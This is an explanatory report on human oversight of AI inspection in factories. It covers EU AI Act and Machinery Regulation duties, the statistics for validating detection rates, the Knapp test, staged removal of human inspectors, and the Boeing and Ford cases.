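The company had built an AI tool to classify deviations, which are departures from its manufacturing procedures. The tool read a description of the incident, asked the person reporting it a few questions, and proposed a risk level and corrective action. The quality team had to approve each classification, and each one looked plausible.

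During a periodic review, Bhandari and the client compared several months of classifications by site. The model had rated every deviation from one site medium or low, though some should have been high risk. This happened because the site handled packaging, while all the model's training data came from a plant making sterile products. The model relied on words from that data, such as "sterile", and when they were missing it rated the incident low, or medium at best.

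The company then tightened its change control, which now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site not covered by the tool's training data.

This account comes from one consultant, who does not give the number of misclassified deviations or describe any harm they caused, but the mechanism is plausible. If a tenth of deviations are normally high risk, the chance of seeing none among 30 is about 4% (0.9³⁰). Someone who looks at all 30 together has good reason to investigate, while a reviewer who approves one a day, mixed with cases from other sites, will probably notice nothing. A packaging site may have fewer serious incidents, so the pattern alone would not have proved an error, and somebody still had to read the cases and check the training data.

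A factory can make the same comparison for image inspection by plotting how often the AI rejects parts, and how often inspectors overrule it, by supplier, mould, line and product. A supplier whose castings never fail inspection is worth a closer look.

### Two frameworks for oversight

Gaube and colleagues separate the task that the AI performs or assists from the oversight of that task, and divide oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight means correcting single outputs, as the quality team was supposed to do. Systemic oversight means reviewing results over days or weeks, and can include retraining the model or redesigning the work. The company found its error at this layer. Compliance oversight means enforcing regulations and contracts. An inspector at a conveyor can do only real-time oversight, so a plant has to assign the other two layers to someone who has the data and the authority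 to act on it.

A framework from a 2025 research seminar defines human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce an AI system's risks, and judges it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Its least demanding form is handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails. Error detection is harder because the person must notice wrong outputs while the AI seems to be working. The most demanding form, synergy, also requires leaving correct outputs alone. A plant could test handover with sessions without the AI, error detection with planted errors, and synergy by counting how often inspectors overrule correct verdicts. The framework is meant for planning oversight and includes no measurements of how well it works.

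Oppermann and colleagues wrote specifically about industrial inspection, after two years of work with technology suppliers and manufacturers in the car, aerospace and coating industries. In their ten principles, they recommend that people actively question the AI's decisions, have clearly defined roles, and leave repetitive or physically straining work to machines. The AI should explain its outputs, offer advice suited to the situation and help people find patterns behind quality problems. Training should adapt to each worker's experience and teach what the AI does well and badly. The company should also record its findings and the unwritten know-how of experienced staff, rather than leave that knowledge to the AI.

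In the proposed system, the AI monitors production continuously, and inspectors step in when it raises an alert or they choose to look at results. A timeline shows every inspector's correction next to the anomalies the system found, which could expose a pattern like the one at the packaging site. When the AI is unsure, the screen could show similar past cases with both the AI's and the inspectors' labels.

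The researchers had not yet tested these ideas in a factory. Working mainly from alerts could also weaken the expertise they want to protect, because inspectors would get little practice when the AI was confident and would seldom see the defects it missed. A plant using this arrangement would need to schedule unaided inspections and checks on samples of parts the AI had passed.

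## What do AI and machinery laws require of human oversight in factories?

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. This normally excludes factory inspection systems, such as a camera that looks for scratches. The Act is stricter about AI that keeps people safe around machines and about software that rates workers.

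### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act divides duties between the provider of a system and the deployer, the organization that uses it. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A factory that trains its own inspection model can therefore be both provider and deployer.

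Article 14 covers the design of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, the people who oversee such a system must be able to do five things, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias
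- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

For a camera that checks brake parts on a moving conveyor, halting in a safe state would also mean holding or diverting the parts so that none reach packing unchecked.

The article is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name, but it requires only that overseers can stay aware of it. Awareness may achieve little, since many students in the life-support experiments accepted a wrong diagnosis despite a warning. A provider could argue that a paragraph in the manual is enough. But the article's first sentence requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and on a stricter reading, a warning that changes nobody's behaviour would hardly meet that standard.

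Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to suit a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It does not require a person to approve every decision, except that two people must normally confirm each match made by systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. A factory could therefore comply by having people review only exceptions, or by running the system automatically while someone monitors it and can stop it.

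The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer, here the factory, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This comes close to the effective authority discussed in the first section. An inspector with five seconds per alarm arguably lacks support, though the article doesn't define "support" or set a minimum time.

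The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. For an inspection camera, that could include keeping the lighting as the provider specified. If the deployer has reason to believe the system endangers people, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before it introduces the system. Within these limits, the deployer may organize its own staff as it chooses.

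### Two routes into the high-risk class

An AI system can become high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its purpose.

Under the product route, the system must be a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a pressure vessel, that falls under one of the EU safety laws listed in the act's Annex I, or be such a product itself. That product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the law. The other route covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including evaluating workers.

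In July 2026, the European Union changed the definition of a safety component and postponed the high-risk rules. Under its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the rules apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Under the amended definition, a component counts as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them, whatever its purpose. The amendment narrows the first criterion, and according to the law's preamble, a safety function does not include "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations". The second criterion remains, so a provider cannot escape the rules just by calling a dangerous system a quality tool.

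The European Commission explains how it reads these terms in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It published the draft on 19 May, before the new definition became law, but the draft already takes a similar view of quality control. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The law firm Jones Day nevertheless expects market surveillance authorities to use them as a benchmark, according to its *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to a vendor's guide, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, but none appears to have come out by early December.

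The rules for borderline cases may change again. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* lists a new Article 6(1a), which applies from 2 August 2028.

### Four cases

The table gives the likely answer for four kinds of factory AI.

| System | High-risk? | Main oversight duties | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera that sorts cosmetic flaws | No | Support for staff's AI literacy | Already in force |
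| AI that checks a safety-critical part | Probably not, but uncertain | Rules for the product in question | Depends on the product |
| AI safety component of a machine | Yes, if the law requires third-party assessment | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with AI requirements to follow by 2 August 2028 |
| AI that scores inspectors for their managers | Yes | Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |

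A camera that sorts phone casings by visible scratches has no safety purpose, and if it fails, a customer gets a scratched phone. The European Commission does not count inconvenience, reputational harm or purely financial loss as endangering anyone. The camera is therefore not high-risk, and the AI Act lets the plant choose between advisory mode, exception review and automatic mode. The same is true of most AI that checks for stains, colour differences or crooked logos.

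One light duty does apply to the scratch-detection camera. Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires all providers and deployers to take measures that support the AI literacy of staff who work with their systems. Under wording in force since July 2026, they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

AI that checks a safety-critical part is harder to classify. Suppose a camera inspects lift safety brakes for cracks. The preamble excludes only the non-safety aspects of quality control, which implies that checking for dangerous cracks could be a safety function. The draft guidelines also count missed detections as a type of failure, and a missed crack could kill someone. Their list of safety functions includes detecting wear in safety-related parts.

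The argument against classifying factory inspection AI as a safety component rests on the words "component of a product". The camera stays in the factory when the lift leaves, so it is not obviously a component of the lift. The draft guidelines describe a safety component as something that is, or is intended to be, part of a regulated product, and their examples are all systems built into machines, vehicles, lifts or other equipment. On this reading, AI that detects worn parts in a lift is a safety component, but AI that inspected the same parts before assembly is not.

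The second reading fits the text better, so this inspection system is probably not high-risk. A court could still disagree, so the plant should record its reasoning. There is less doubt about how Article 14 applies to car parts, because vehicle safety laws are listed in Section B of Annex I. Most of the AI Act, including Articles 14 and 26, does not apply directly to high-risk AI in products under that section. Whatever the AI Act requires, the maker of a lift or a car must still meet the safety rules for that product.

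The third case is AI that protects people from a machine. The Commission's example is a camera system that detects a person in a robot cell and makes the robot slow down or stop. Its purpose is to prevent injury, so it is clearly a safety component. Whether it is also high-risk depends on the Machinery Regulation, which determines when a machine or component needs third-party assessment.

Software that adjusts machine settings can also be a safety component if its failure could be dangerous. The draft guidelines give the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a failure could cause a fire or explosion or produce carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, AI that tunes an industrial oven to reduce defects could be a safety component if a wrong setting could start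 a fire. That argument would be weaker if fixed limits outside the AI's control, like the guard in Joo and Kim's experiment, ensured that a wrong setting could only spoil products.

Software that scores inspectors is the clearest high-risk case. Annex III covers AI intended to monitor or evaluate how people perform at work, and the European Commission interprets performance to include quality as well as speed. A model that compares each inspector's verdicts with its own and sends a ranking to the shift manager would be high-risk even if the manager made every final decision about pay and shifts, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose.

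Annex III systems can be exempt from the high-risk class if they perform only a narrow or preparatory task. The draft guidelines give the example of a manufacturer whose AI compiles attendance records into monthly reports without rating anyone. This exemption would not cover the inspector ranking. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that it excludes systems that profile people, which includes automated evaluation of their work performance.

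The Commission would not class AI as high-risk if it flags possible mistakes only to the worker and is not designed to push for more output. A screen that privately prompts an inspector to recheck a solder joint should therefore fall outside the high-risk rules. The rules would probably apply if the software also reported every ignored prompt to a supervisor.

Counting how many of the planted defects described in the previous section an inspector caught is simple arithmetic and probably not AI under the act's definition, which requires a system to infer its outputs. If an AI model analyses the inspector's mistakes and produces a performance score, the high-risk rules probably apply. The draft makes an exception for AI used purely for safety reasons, but a plant could hardly rely on it if the scores also affected bonuses.

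From December 2027, a factory that uses such scores must inform its workers and assign a competent person who can set a score aside, for example after a week of unusually difficult parts. Article 2(11), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows national law and collective agreements to protect workers further. The law can protect an inspector's appraisal more than the inspection itself, because the high-risk rules cover threats to health, safety and fundamental rights, and not cosmetic defects such as a scratch on a phone.

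Older systems may avoid the high-risk rules for years. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026) explains that if a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without new obligations. A factory could therefore install scoring software in 2029 without these duties if the software's design dates from 2027. A significant design change ends the exemption, but it is unclear whether regular retraining on new data would count as one.

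### Machines that change their own behaviour

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers the safety of machines themselves, so the reject arm on an inspection line must meet its requirements even if the camera that controls the arm only detects scratches. A factory that builds machinery for its own use counts as the manufacturer and has the same duties.

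A European Parliament summary lists six categories of equipment that always need third-party assessment. Two of them are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety, and machines with such systems built in.

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation (a different list from the AI Act's Annex III) sets the requirements. The manufacturer's risk assessment must consider how the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. It must also be possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year. Where relevant, the machine must give operators an understandable explanation of what it is going to do and why.

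These rules give operators some of what Article 14 would, including information and a means of correction, but they do not mention automation bias.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is disputed. The narrow reading covers only systems that continue to learn after installation. Intertek (2025) argues that the term also covers models that stopped learning before delivery, because training has already made their behaviour complex and hard to predict. On that reading, most safety components based on machine learning would need the stricter treatment. Intertek sells testing services, so it has a commercial interest in the broad reading.

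The dispute could decide whether the robot-cell camera is high-risk under the AI Act. If its fixed model counts as self-evolving, the camera needs third-party assessment and is high-risk. If not, the camera could fall outside the high-risk class even though it exists to prevent injuries, unless the robot cell belongs to another category that requires such an assessment.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a later digital change that the manufacturer did not plan can be a "substantial modification" if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs extra protection. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that anyone who modifies machinery will have to assess the risk. A plant that retrains the robot-cell camera on its own pictures should first check whether the manufacturer planned for this.

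### Removing duplicate duties or leaving a gap?

Until July 2026, makers of high-risk machinery could expect to follow both the AI Act's detailed requirements and the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus then moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so only the classification rule in Article 6(1) and a few mostly procedural provisions of the Act now apply directly to high-risk AI in machines.

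The Commission must add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers the legislation grants. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the text. The new rules must reflect Article 14, the other design requirements for high-risk systems, and four articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

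Supporters say this removes duplication without lowering protection. A maker of robot cells can follow one law instead of working out how two fit together. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) says the amendments remove overlapping requirements while ensuring an equivalent level of health and safety. Parliament approved the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

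The case for later dates is also strong. Companies can show compliance most easily by following harmonised standards, which are technical standards that carry a legal presumption of conformity. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, by October 2026. More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

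Others see a risk that protection will be lost in the move. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardization, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement over the list of product laws delayed the final deal.

The text supports some of this concern. Article 26 is not on the list of provisions that the delegated acts must reflect. A machine's manufacturer will have to make human oversight possible, but the AI Act will no longer require the factory to assign someone competent, trained and authorized to carry it out. Read literally, even the AI literacy duty does not apply to high-risk AI in machines, although it does apply to the scratch camera. EU workplace safety law fills part of the gap because it still requires employers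 to train workers to use equipment safely, but it does not specifically require them to assign a person with the authority to overrule an AI system.

Manufacturers might also have only a few months to adapt to the final rules. A delegated act takes effect only after Parliament and the Council have had two months to object, and either can extend this to four. The Commission could submit the rules as late as April 2028 and still meet the deadline, even with an extension. Until the new rules apply, human oversight requirements will have to come largely from the Machinery Regulation's provisions on self-evolving systems.

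Removing duplicate design rules seems justified if the delegated acts reproduce Article 14 faithfully. Leaving out Article 26 is harder to defend, because the ability to override a machine is of little use if nobody at the factory has the training or authority to do so. The change does not affect the scratch camera or most other defect detection, which was never likely to be high-risk.

### Outside the EU, and voluntary standards

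South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to the EU's approach. It requires human supervision of "high-impact" AI in listed fields, such as energy, medical devices, nuclear facilities and hiring. The list does not include general manufacturing, so the Act would not normally require human supervision of AI used for ordinary defect detection.

The United States has no general federal law on AI in factories. The machine-guarding rule of OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, requires employers to protect workers from dangerous moving parts. It mentions electronic safety devices as one way to do this but does not require a person to oversee the devices' decisions.

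China regulates particular uses of AI instead of having one broad act. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exclude companies that only use the technology internally. Its Product Quality Law requires products to pass inspection but does not require a human inspector.

Voluntary standards can cover systems that these laws do not. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organization should manage its AI, including how it should assign responsibilities, assess risks, monitor results and audit itself. Outside auditors can certify a company against the standard, and a customer could require certification in a contract. The AI Risk Management Framework, published the same year by the US standards agency NIST, has no certification but recommends that organizations define, assess and document how people will oversee their AI.

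A plant could use either to decide who reviews the results from its scratch-detection camera and who may switch the camera off. But neither sets a minimum detection rate or a number of inspectors per line, and a certified plant may still have inspectors who accept whatever result the AI gives. ISO/IEC 42001 certification also does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, which only the harmonised standards provide.

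## What evidence would justify removing the inspector?

A plant can justify removing its inspector if no more defective parts get through than before and the additional good parts rejected cost less than the inspector did. No factory appears to have published such a comparison for AI. The arguments on both sides therefore rest mostly on evidence from other settings, though a plant can test many of them on its own parts.

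### The case for removal

Inspectors are inconsistent, and the same person may reject a part in the morning and pass it in the afternoon. The pooled experiments described earlier suggest that when an AI performs better than the inspector, giving the inspector the final word makes the results worse.

An inspector who can't reliably catch an AI's errors can still make a faulty system look safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies, by assuming they can, legitimize faulty algorithms and give a false sense of security. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who signs off on each decision, and that official takes the blame when something goes wrong.

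If a customer asks how many cracked castings get through and the plant replies that an inspector checks every one, the answer sounds reassuring but doesn't include a detection rate.

Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, asks why an overseer has to be human. A programmed check with fixed limits may be more predictable than an operator who is ill, poorly trained or under pressure from managers. Salgado-Criado would give routine decisions to whichever is better on speed, reliability, cost and precision, and combine the two if neither is better on all four. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, goes further and recommends human monitors only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in the given case.

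Walter's rule puts the burden of proof on the inspector. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and to show that the proposed oversight works, and writes that the answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight". Green's rule suits factories better, because proving that an inspector is useless doesn't show that the camera works well.

The case for removal is strongest when the inspector sees only the parts that the machine rejected, and so can add escapes but not prevent them. In the earlier example of 100,000 parts, removing the inspector would cut escapes from 49 to 25 and scrap about 1,800 more sound parts. The plant then only has to work out whether it can afford the extra scrap.

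### What the plant would lose

An inspector may notice a kind of defect that nobody trained the AI to find. How often this happens is unknown, but a plant can check its complaint and repair records, which should show who first reported each new kind of defect over the past few years. If inspectors at the station under review found most of them, removing the inspector is risky. If customers or a later electrical test found most of them, the inspector was not offering much protection against new defects.

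A second automated check could replace the inspector, but two models trained on the same images may fail on the same parts. The second model would then add little, as would an inspector who misses the same defects as the machine. No model can find a crack that the lighting hides from the camera, but a person can find such a flaw by tilting the part. An X-ray or electrical test is also more likely than a second camera model to catch what the first one misses.

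Salgado-Criado interviewed ten managers at Spanish service companies, such as airlines and banks, and found no AI system overseen only by another digital agent. The main reason was that companies want a person to be accountable for what the system does. These interviews are weak evidence about factories, and accountability doesn't require a person to inspect every part. Salgado-Criado points out that when a lift injures someone, the manufacturer, the maintenance company or the user may be responsible, although nobody decided each movement of the lift.

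Salgado-Criado also separates control from oversight. Someone who reviews every item is part of the control system, while an overseer watches the whole system from outside and has the authority to change or withdraw it. By this definition, inspectors at every station don't by themselves provide oversight. A plant can remove the inspector from the line and still have human oversight, as long as a quality manager follows the results and can switch the AI off.

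An inspector's expert labels are hard to replace. Once the AI's verdicts are the only record, engineers who retrain the model on them teach it to miss the same defects. The plant could instead pay an expert to label random samples, which takes far less time than inspecting everything. But today's experts learned by inspecting thousands of parts, and a plant that stops training inspectors will eventually have nobody to label the samples.

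### 299 defects without a miss

If a machine's true detection rate is *d*, the chance that it catches *n* defective items in a row is *dⁿ*, assuming that each item is an independent test. At a detection rate of 99%, the chance of catching 299 in a row is

0.99²⁹⁹ = 4.95%

If the machine catches all 299 defective items in a test, the plant can say with 95% confidence that the machine detects at least 99% of defects, because a machine with a lower detection rate would catch all 299 less than 5% of the time. When 0.5% of parts are defective, ordinary production yields 299 defects in about 60,000 parts (299 / 0.005 = 59,800).

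| Detection rate to demonstrate | Defective items needed, with no miss | Parts needed at 0.5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 2,800 |
| 95% | 59 | 11,800 |
| 99% | 299 | 59,800 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 599,000 |

The machine should be held to the detection rate that the line achieves now. If it replaces an inspector who works alone and finds 80% of defects, it has to beat 80%, and a test to show this needs only 14 defective items. If a person and a machine already inspect every part and either may reject it, the machine alone has to match the pair, which caught between 96% and 99% of defects in the earlier example.

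A test that allows no misses often fails good machines. A machine that detects 99.5% of defects has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 defective items without a miss. The plant can allow for bad luck by testing more defective items, since one miss in 473 or two in 628 also demonstrates 99% detection.

The result holds only for the kinds of defect in the sample, in the proportions in which they occurred. Suppose 290 of the 299 defects are scratches and nine are cracks. Detecting all nine cracks shows only that the detection rate for cracks is at least about 72%, with 95% confidence (0.72⁹ ≈ 5%). At the same prevalence, collecting 299 cracks would take about two million parts. The sample also provides no evidence about kinds of defect that first appear later. If one damaged mould produced 100 of the scratches, they are closer to one independent test than to 100.

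The plant could test the machine on stored defective parts instead of waiting for new ones, but an archive contains only defects that somebody found. The same problem arises if the plant uses the inspectors' verdicts to determine which parts are defective, because a machine that misses exactly the defects they miss would get a perfect score.

### The Knapp test for injectable medicines

Drug makers must show that automation does not lower quality. For particles in injectable products, they usually compare the machine with human inspectors using the Knapp test, which Knapp and Kushner published in 1980. The test treats detection as a probability because people do not always give the same verdict on the same container.

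A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how the drug company LEO Pharma used the test at its site in Vernouillet, France. Staff assembled a kit in which 10% of the units contained particles, such as glass, steel, fibres or bits of piston seal, in several sizes. Five inspectors each inspected the kit ten times, giving 50 verdicts per unit. The share of rejections determined each unit's zone: accept (below 30%), grey (30% to just under 70%) or reject (70% and above).

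Only the reject zone counts towards the result. The machine inspects the kit repeatedly, and its average rejection rate for the units in that zone must be at least as high as the people's. An invented kit of five containers shows how this works:

| Container | People reject it | Machine rejects it | In the reject zone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| B | 90% | 100% | Yes |
| C | 74% | 64% | Yes |
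| D | 50% | 10% | No |
| E | 10% | 0% | No |

On containers A, B and C, people and the machine both average 88%, so the machine passes. But the machine does worse than people on C and much worse on D, and across all five containers it averages 55% while people average 65%. A plant that wants to remove its inspectors should therefore also compare people and the machine in the grey zone and on each kind of particle separately. A3P says staff may test the other zones "for information purposes". The pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE also considers the method too limited for detailed analysis.

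In another respect, the test is strict on the machine. Particles are far more common in the kit than in production, which probably keeps people alert, so the machine has to match inspectors who are close to their best. The test gives it no credit for finding particles that people usually miss. On a real line, those finds may even look like mistakes. *Automated Visual Inspection* explains that machines recognize much smaller particles than people do, so they keep rejecting units that an employee would pass.

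A machine can also reject the right container for the wrong reason. LEO Pharma's product may contain harmless air bubbles, so staff had to check whether the machine had reacted to the particle or to a bubble. Fifty runs in front of several cameras produced about 4,000 image sequences for them to look through.

Fewer runs would have been enough. Tables published by Knapp and Abramson give a constant for each pair of human and machine detection rates. Dividing that constant by the number of units in the reject zone gives the number of runs needed for 95% confidence. When both rates are 88%, the constant is 914, so 80 units need 12 runs (914 / 80 = 11.4) and 30 units need 31. Repeating the runs measures each unit more precisely, but it does not add new kinds of defect.

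The method could also be used for products other than medicines. A foundry could have its inspectors judge 200 castings ten times each and use the results as the standard an AI must meet. Inspectors might recognize a distinctive casting the second time, so the foundry would need to shuffle the order and spread the sessions out.

### Removal in four stages

A plant can hand over authority to the machine gradually, with written conditions for each step, instead of basing the whole decision on one test. The figures below are an example for a line that makes 20,000 parts a day, 0.5% of them defective, with a machine that should detect 99% of defects and falsely reject 2% of sound parts.

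| Stage | Who decides | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Inspectors, who cannot see the AI's verdicts | The AI misses at most 2 of 628 confirmed defects, across at least 30 batches | Engineers change the model, which restarts the count |
| Advisory mode | Inspectors, who see the AI's verdicts | A month of overrules reveals no kind of defect that the AI regularly misses | Such a kind appears |
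| Exception review | The AI in clear cases, a person in the rest | The AI misses at most 2 of 628 planted defects among the cases it decides alone | The AI misses 2 of a day's 20 planted defects, or a sample contains a new kind |
| Automatic mode with sampling | The AI | – | The same, or the reject rate leaves its normal range |

Silent running provides the best evidence because the inspector and the AI don't influence each other. This line would produce 628 defects in about a week, but a week may cover only one material batch and one set of tools. Practitioners warned in slides from a Parenteral Drug Association conference that a plant cannot overcome false rejects until it has data from around 30 batches (PDA, 2024).

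The overlap between the two sets of verdicts also gives an estimate of how many defects both missed. Suppose that in one day inspectors find 80 defects and the machine finds 95, including 76 that the inspectors also found. If their errors are independent, the total number of defects is about 80 × 95 / 76 = 100. Together they found 99, so both missed about one. If they tend to miss the same defects, the number missed by both is higher.

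Growing agreement between inspectors and the AI doesn't justify moving beyond advisory mode, because inspectors may have started to follow the AI. Salgado-Criado's managers described a similar change. At first they examined many cases in detail and risked trusting the model too little, but later they looked mainly at totals and risked trusting it too much.

In the last two stages, random samples of accepted parts can reveal new kinds of defect, but they are a slow way to confirm the detection rate, because if the machine catches 99% of defects, only about one accepted part in 20,000 is defective. Planting known defects is much faster. At 20 a day, it takes about a month to plant 628 of them.

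The rule for bringing the inspector back has to allow for chance. A machine that detects 99% of defects misses one of the 20 planted each day roughly every five days, so a single miss should not trigger a return. It misses two or more in one day only about once in two months. If its detection rate falls to 90%, it misses two or more on 61% of days, so the plant would usually detect the decline within two days.

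*Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)*, guidance for medicine makers, warns that routinely interrupting inspection to test with planted parts could mix those parts with real product. It considers such tests of limited value on modern machines that monitor their own cameras and lighting, but says they may be appropriate after maintenance. Planted pictures avoid the mix-up but do not test the camera.

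An alarm on the reject rate is cheaper but less sensitive. This machine should reject about 497 parts a day, and chance alone would rarely take the count outside 430 to 565. If the machine missed every defect but still rejected 2% of sound parts, the count would drop to about 400 and set off the alarm. If it missed half the defects, the count would be about 450, which is within the normal range for any single day.

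Returning to manual inspection also requires enough inspectors. At ten seconds a part, inspecting 20,000 parts by hand takes 56 hours, or seven inspectors on eight-hour shifts. A plant that has kept only one would have to stop the line or hold most of its output, so managers would be tempted to ignore the alarm. Before the last stage, managers should know where the other six would come from and when they last inspected parts without the AI.

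### Boeing and Ford

The best-documented case of removal and reversal is Boeing's, which did not involve AI. *Boeing braces for battle—with its own union* (Tully, 2024) describes how the company cut inspections at its plants near Seattle. In early 2019 Boeing publicly presented a plan under which mechanics would use smart tools and check much of their own work, and 900 of its 3,000 inspectors would move to other jobs within two years. The Bend Bulletin's *Boeing overhauls quality controls* reports that, for some work, inspectors would check one part in every 100 or 1,000. According to the machinists' union, Boeing removed about 3,200 of the 14,300 inspections on each 737 Max between 2017 and 2019.

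The executive in charge argued that inspections were at best 87% effective and that a second check adds nothing when a process is stable. The 87% figure is a weak argument for removal. If mechanics leave 100 defects and inspectors find 87, 13 remain. Without inspectors, the new tools would have to prevent 87 of the 100 to leave the same 13. Boeing predicted a radical improvement, but no published data show whether defects rose or fell.

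In May 2021 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, upheld the union's complaints in all ten cases, finding that Boeing had given inspection authority to production staff who lacked the right training or certification. The ruling did not measure how many defects got through. That month the union announced, in IAM District 70's *IAM District 751 Sees Critical Inspections Reinstated at Boeing*, that the company was restoring inspections and had recalled many laid-off inspectors. By January 2024 Boeing had about 3,600 inspectors, 20% more than its peak before the pandemic.

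That month, a door plug blew out of a 737 Max in flight. The evidence does not establish that the earlier cuts were to blame. Workers had opened the plug without the required paperwork, and there is no sign that anyone told inspectors about the job. Even after inspections were restored, staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) questioned the qualifications and independence of people who inspect Boeing's work in a September 2024 memo.

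Ford's case involves AI, but it concerns engineers rather than line inspectors. Cabili (2026), in *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality control fails*, reports that the carmaker had relied too heavily on AI for quality and hired 350 veteran engineers over three years. A vice president said the company had wrongly believed that feeding its design requirements to AI would produce a high-quality product. The engineers now train younger staff and lead troubleshooting, and they have rebuilt the AI tools to flag defects before parts reach the assembly line.

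*Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (Stan, 2026) describes all 350 as rehired, but according to the Taiwanese news site TechNews, only some were former employees. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in JD Power's survey of new-car quality, and its chief executive says lower warranty and recall costs have saved hundreds of millions of dollars. These improvements are real, but nobody has separated the engineers' contribution from the effects of the rebuilt AI or other changes over three years. Ford also kept the AI. Its experience supports having experts build and correct such systems, but provides little evidence about whether a person should look at every part.

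### Inspectors' jobs: forecasts and counts

*Safety First! Projected growth in safety inspection occupations 2016–26* (Zilberman, 2019) presented a US government forecast that the number of quality control inspectors would fall by 10.7% in ten years because machines were taking over their work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quality Control Inspectors*, updated in August 2026, differs greatly from that forecast.

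| Year | US inspectors | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 520,700 | Estimate of actual jobs |
| 2025 | 602,000 | Estimate of actual jobs |
| 2026 | 465,200 | Forecast published by 2019 |
| 2035 | 617,200 | Forecast published in 2026 |

Employment rose by about 16% between 2016 and 2025, although the bureau had forecast a fall. It now forecasts growth of 3% by 2035. It still expects automation to reduce demand for some inspectors, but argues that people will have to keep testing products for qualities like taste and texture. Because the last forecast was so far off, the new one deserves little weight in a plant's decision.

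A separate survey of households is less encouraging for inspectors. It shows 723,000 full-time inspectors in 2024 and 655,000 in 2025, a drop of 9% (FRED, *Employed full time*). The two series count workers differently, so their totals are not comparable. The drop could be an early effect of AI, but the survey does not record causes, and the number fell faster during a recession long before today's image models, from 711,000 in 2008 to 531,000 in 2009.

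National totals also don't show how many inspectors work on each line, and about 36% of US inspectors work outside manufacturing. If factories make more products or customers demand more testing, the number of inspectors can rise while AI takes over a growing share of the checks.
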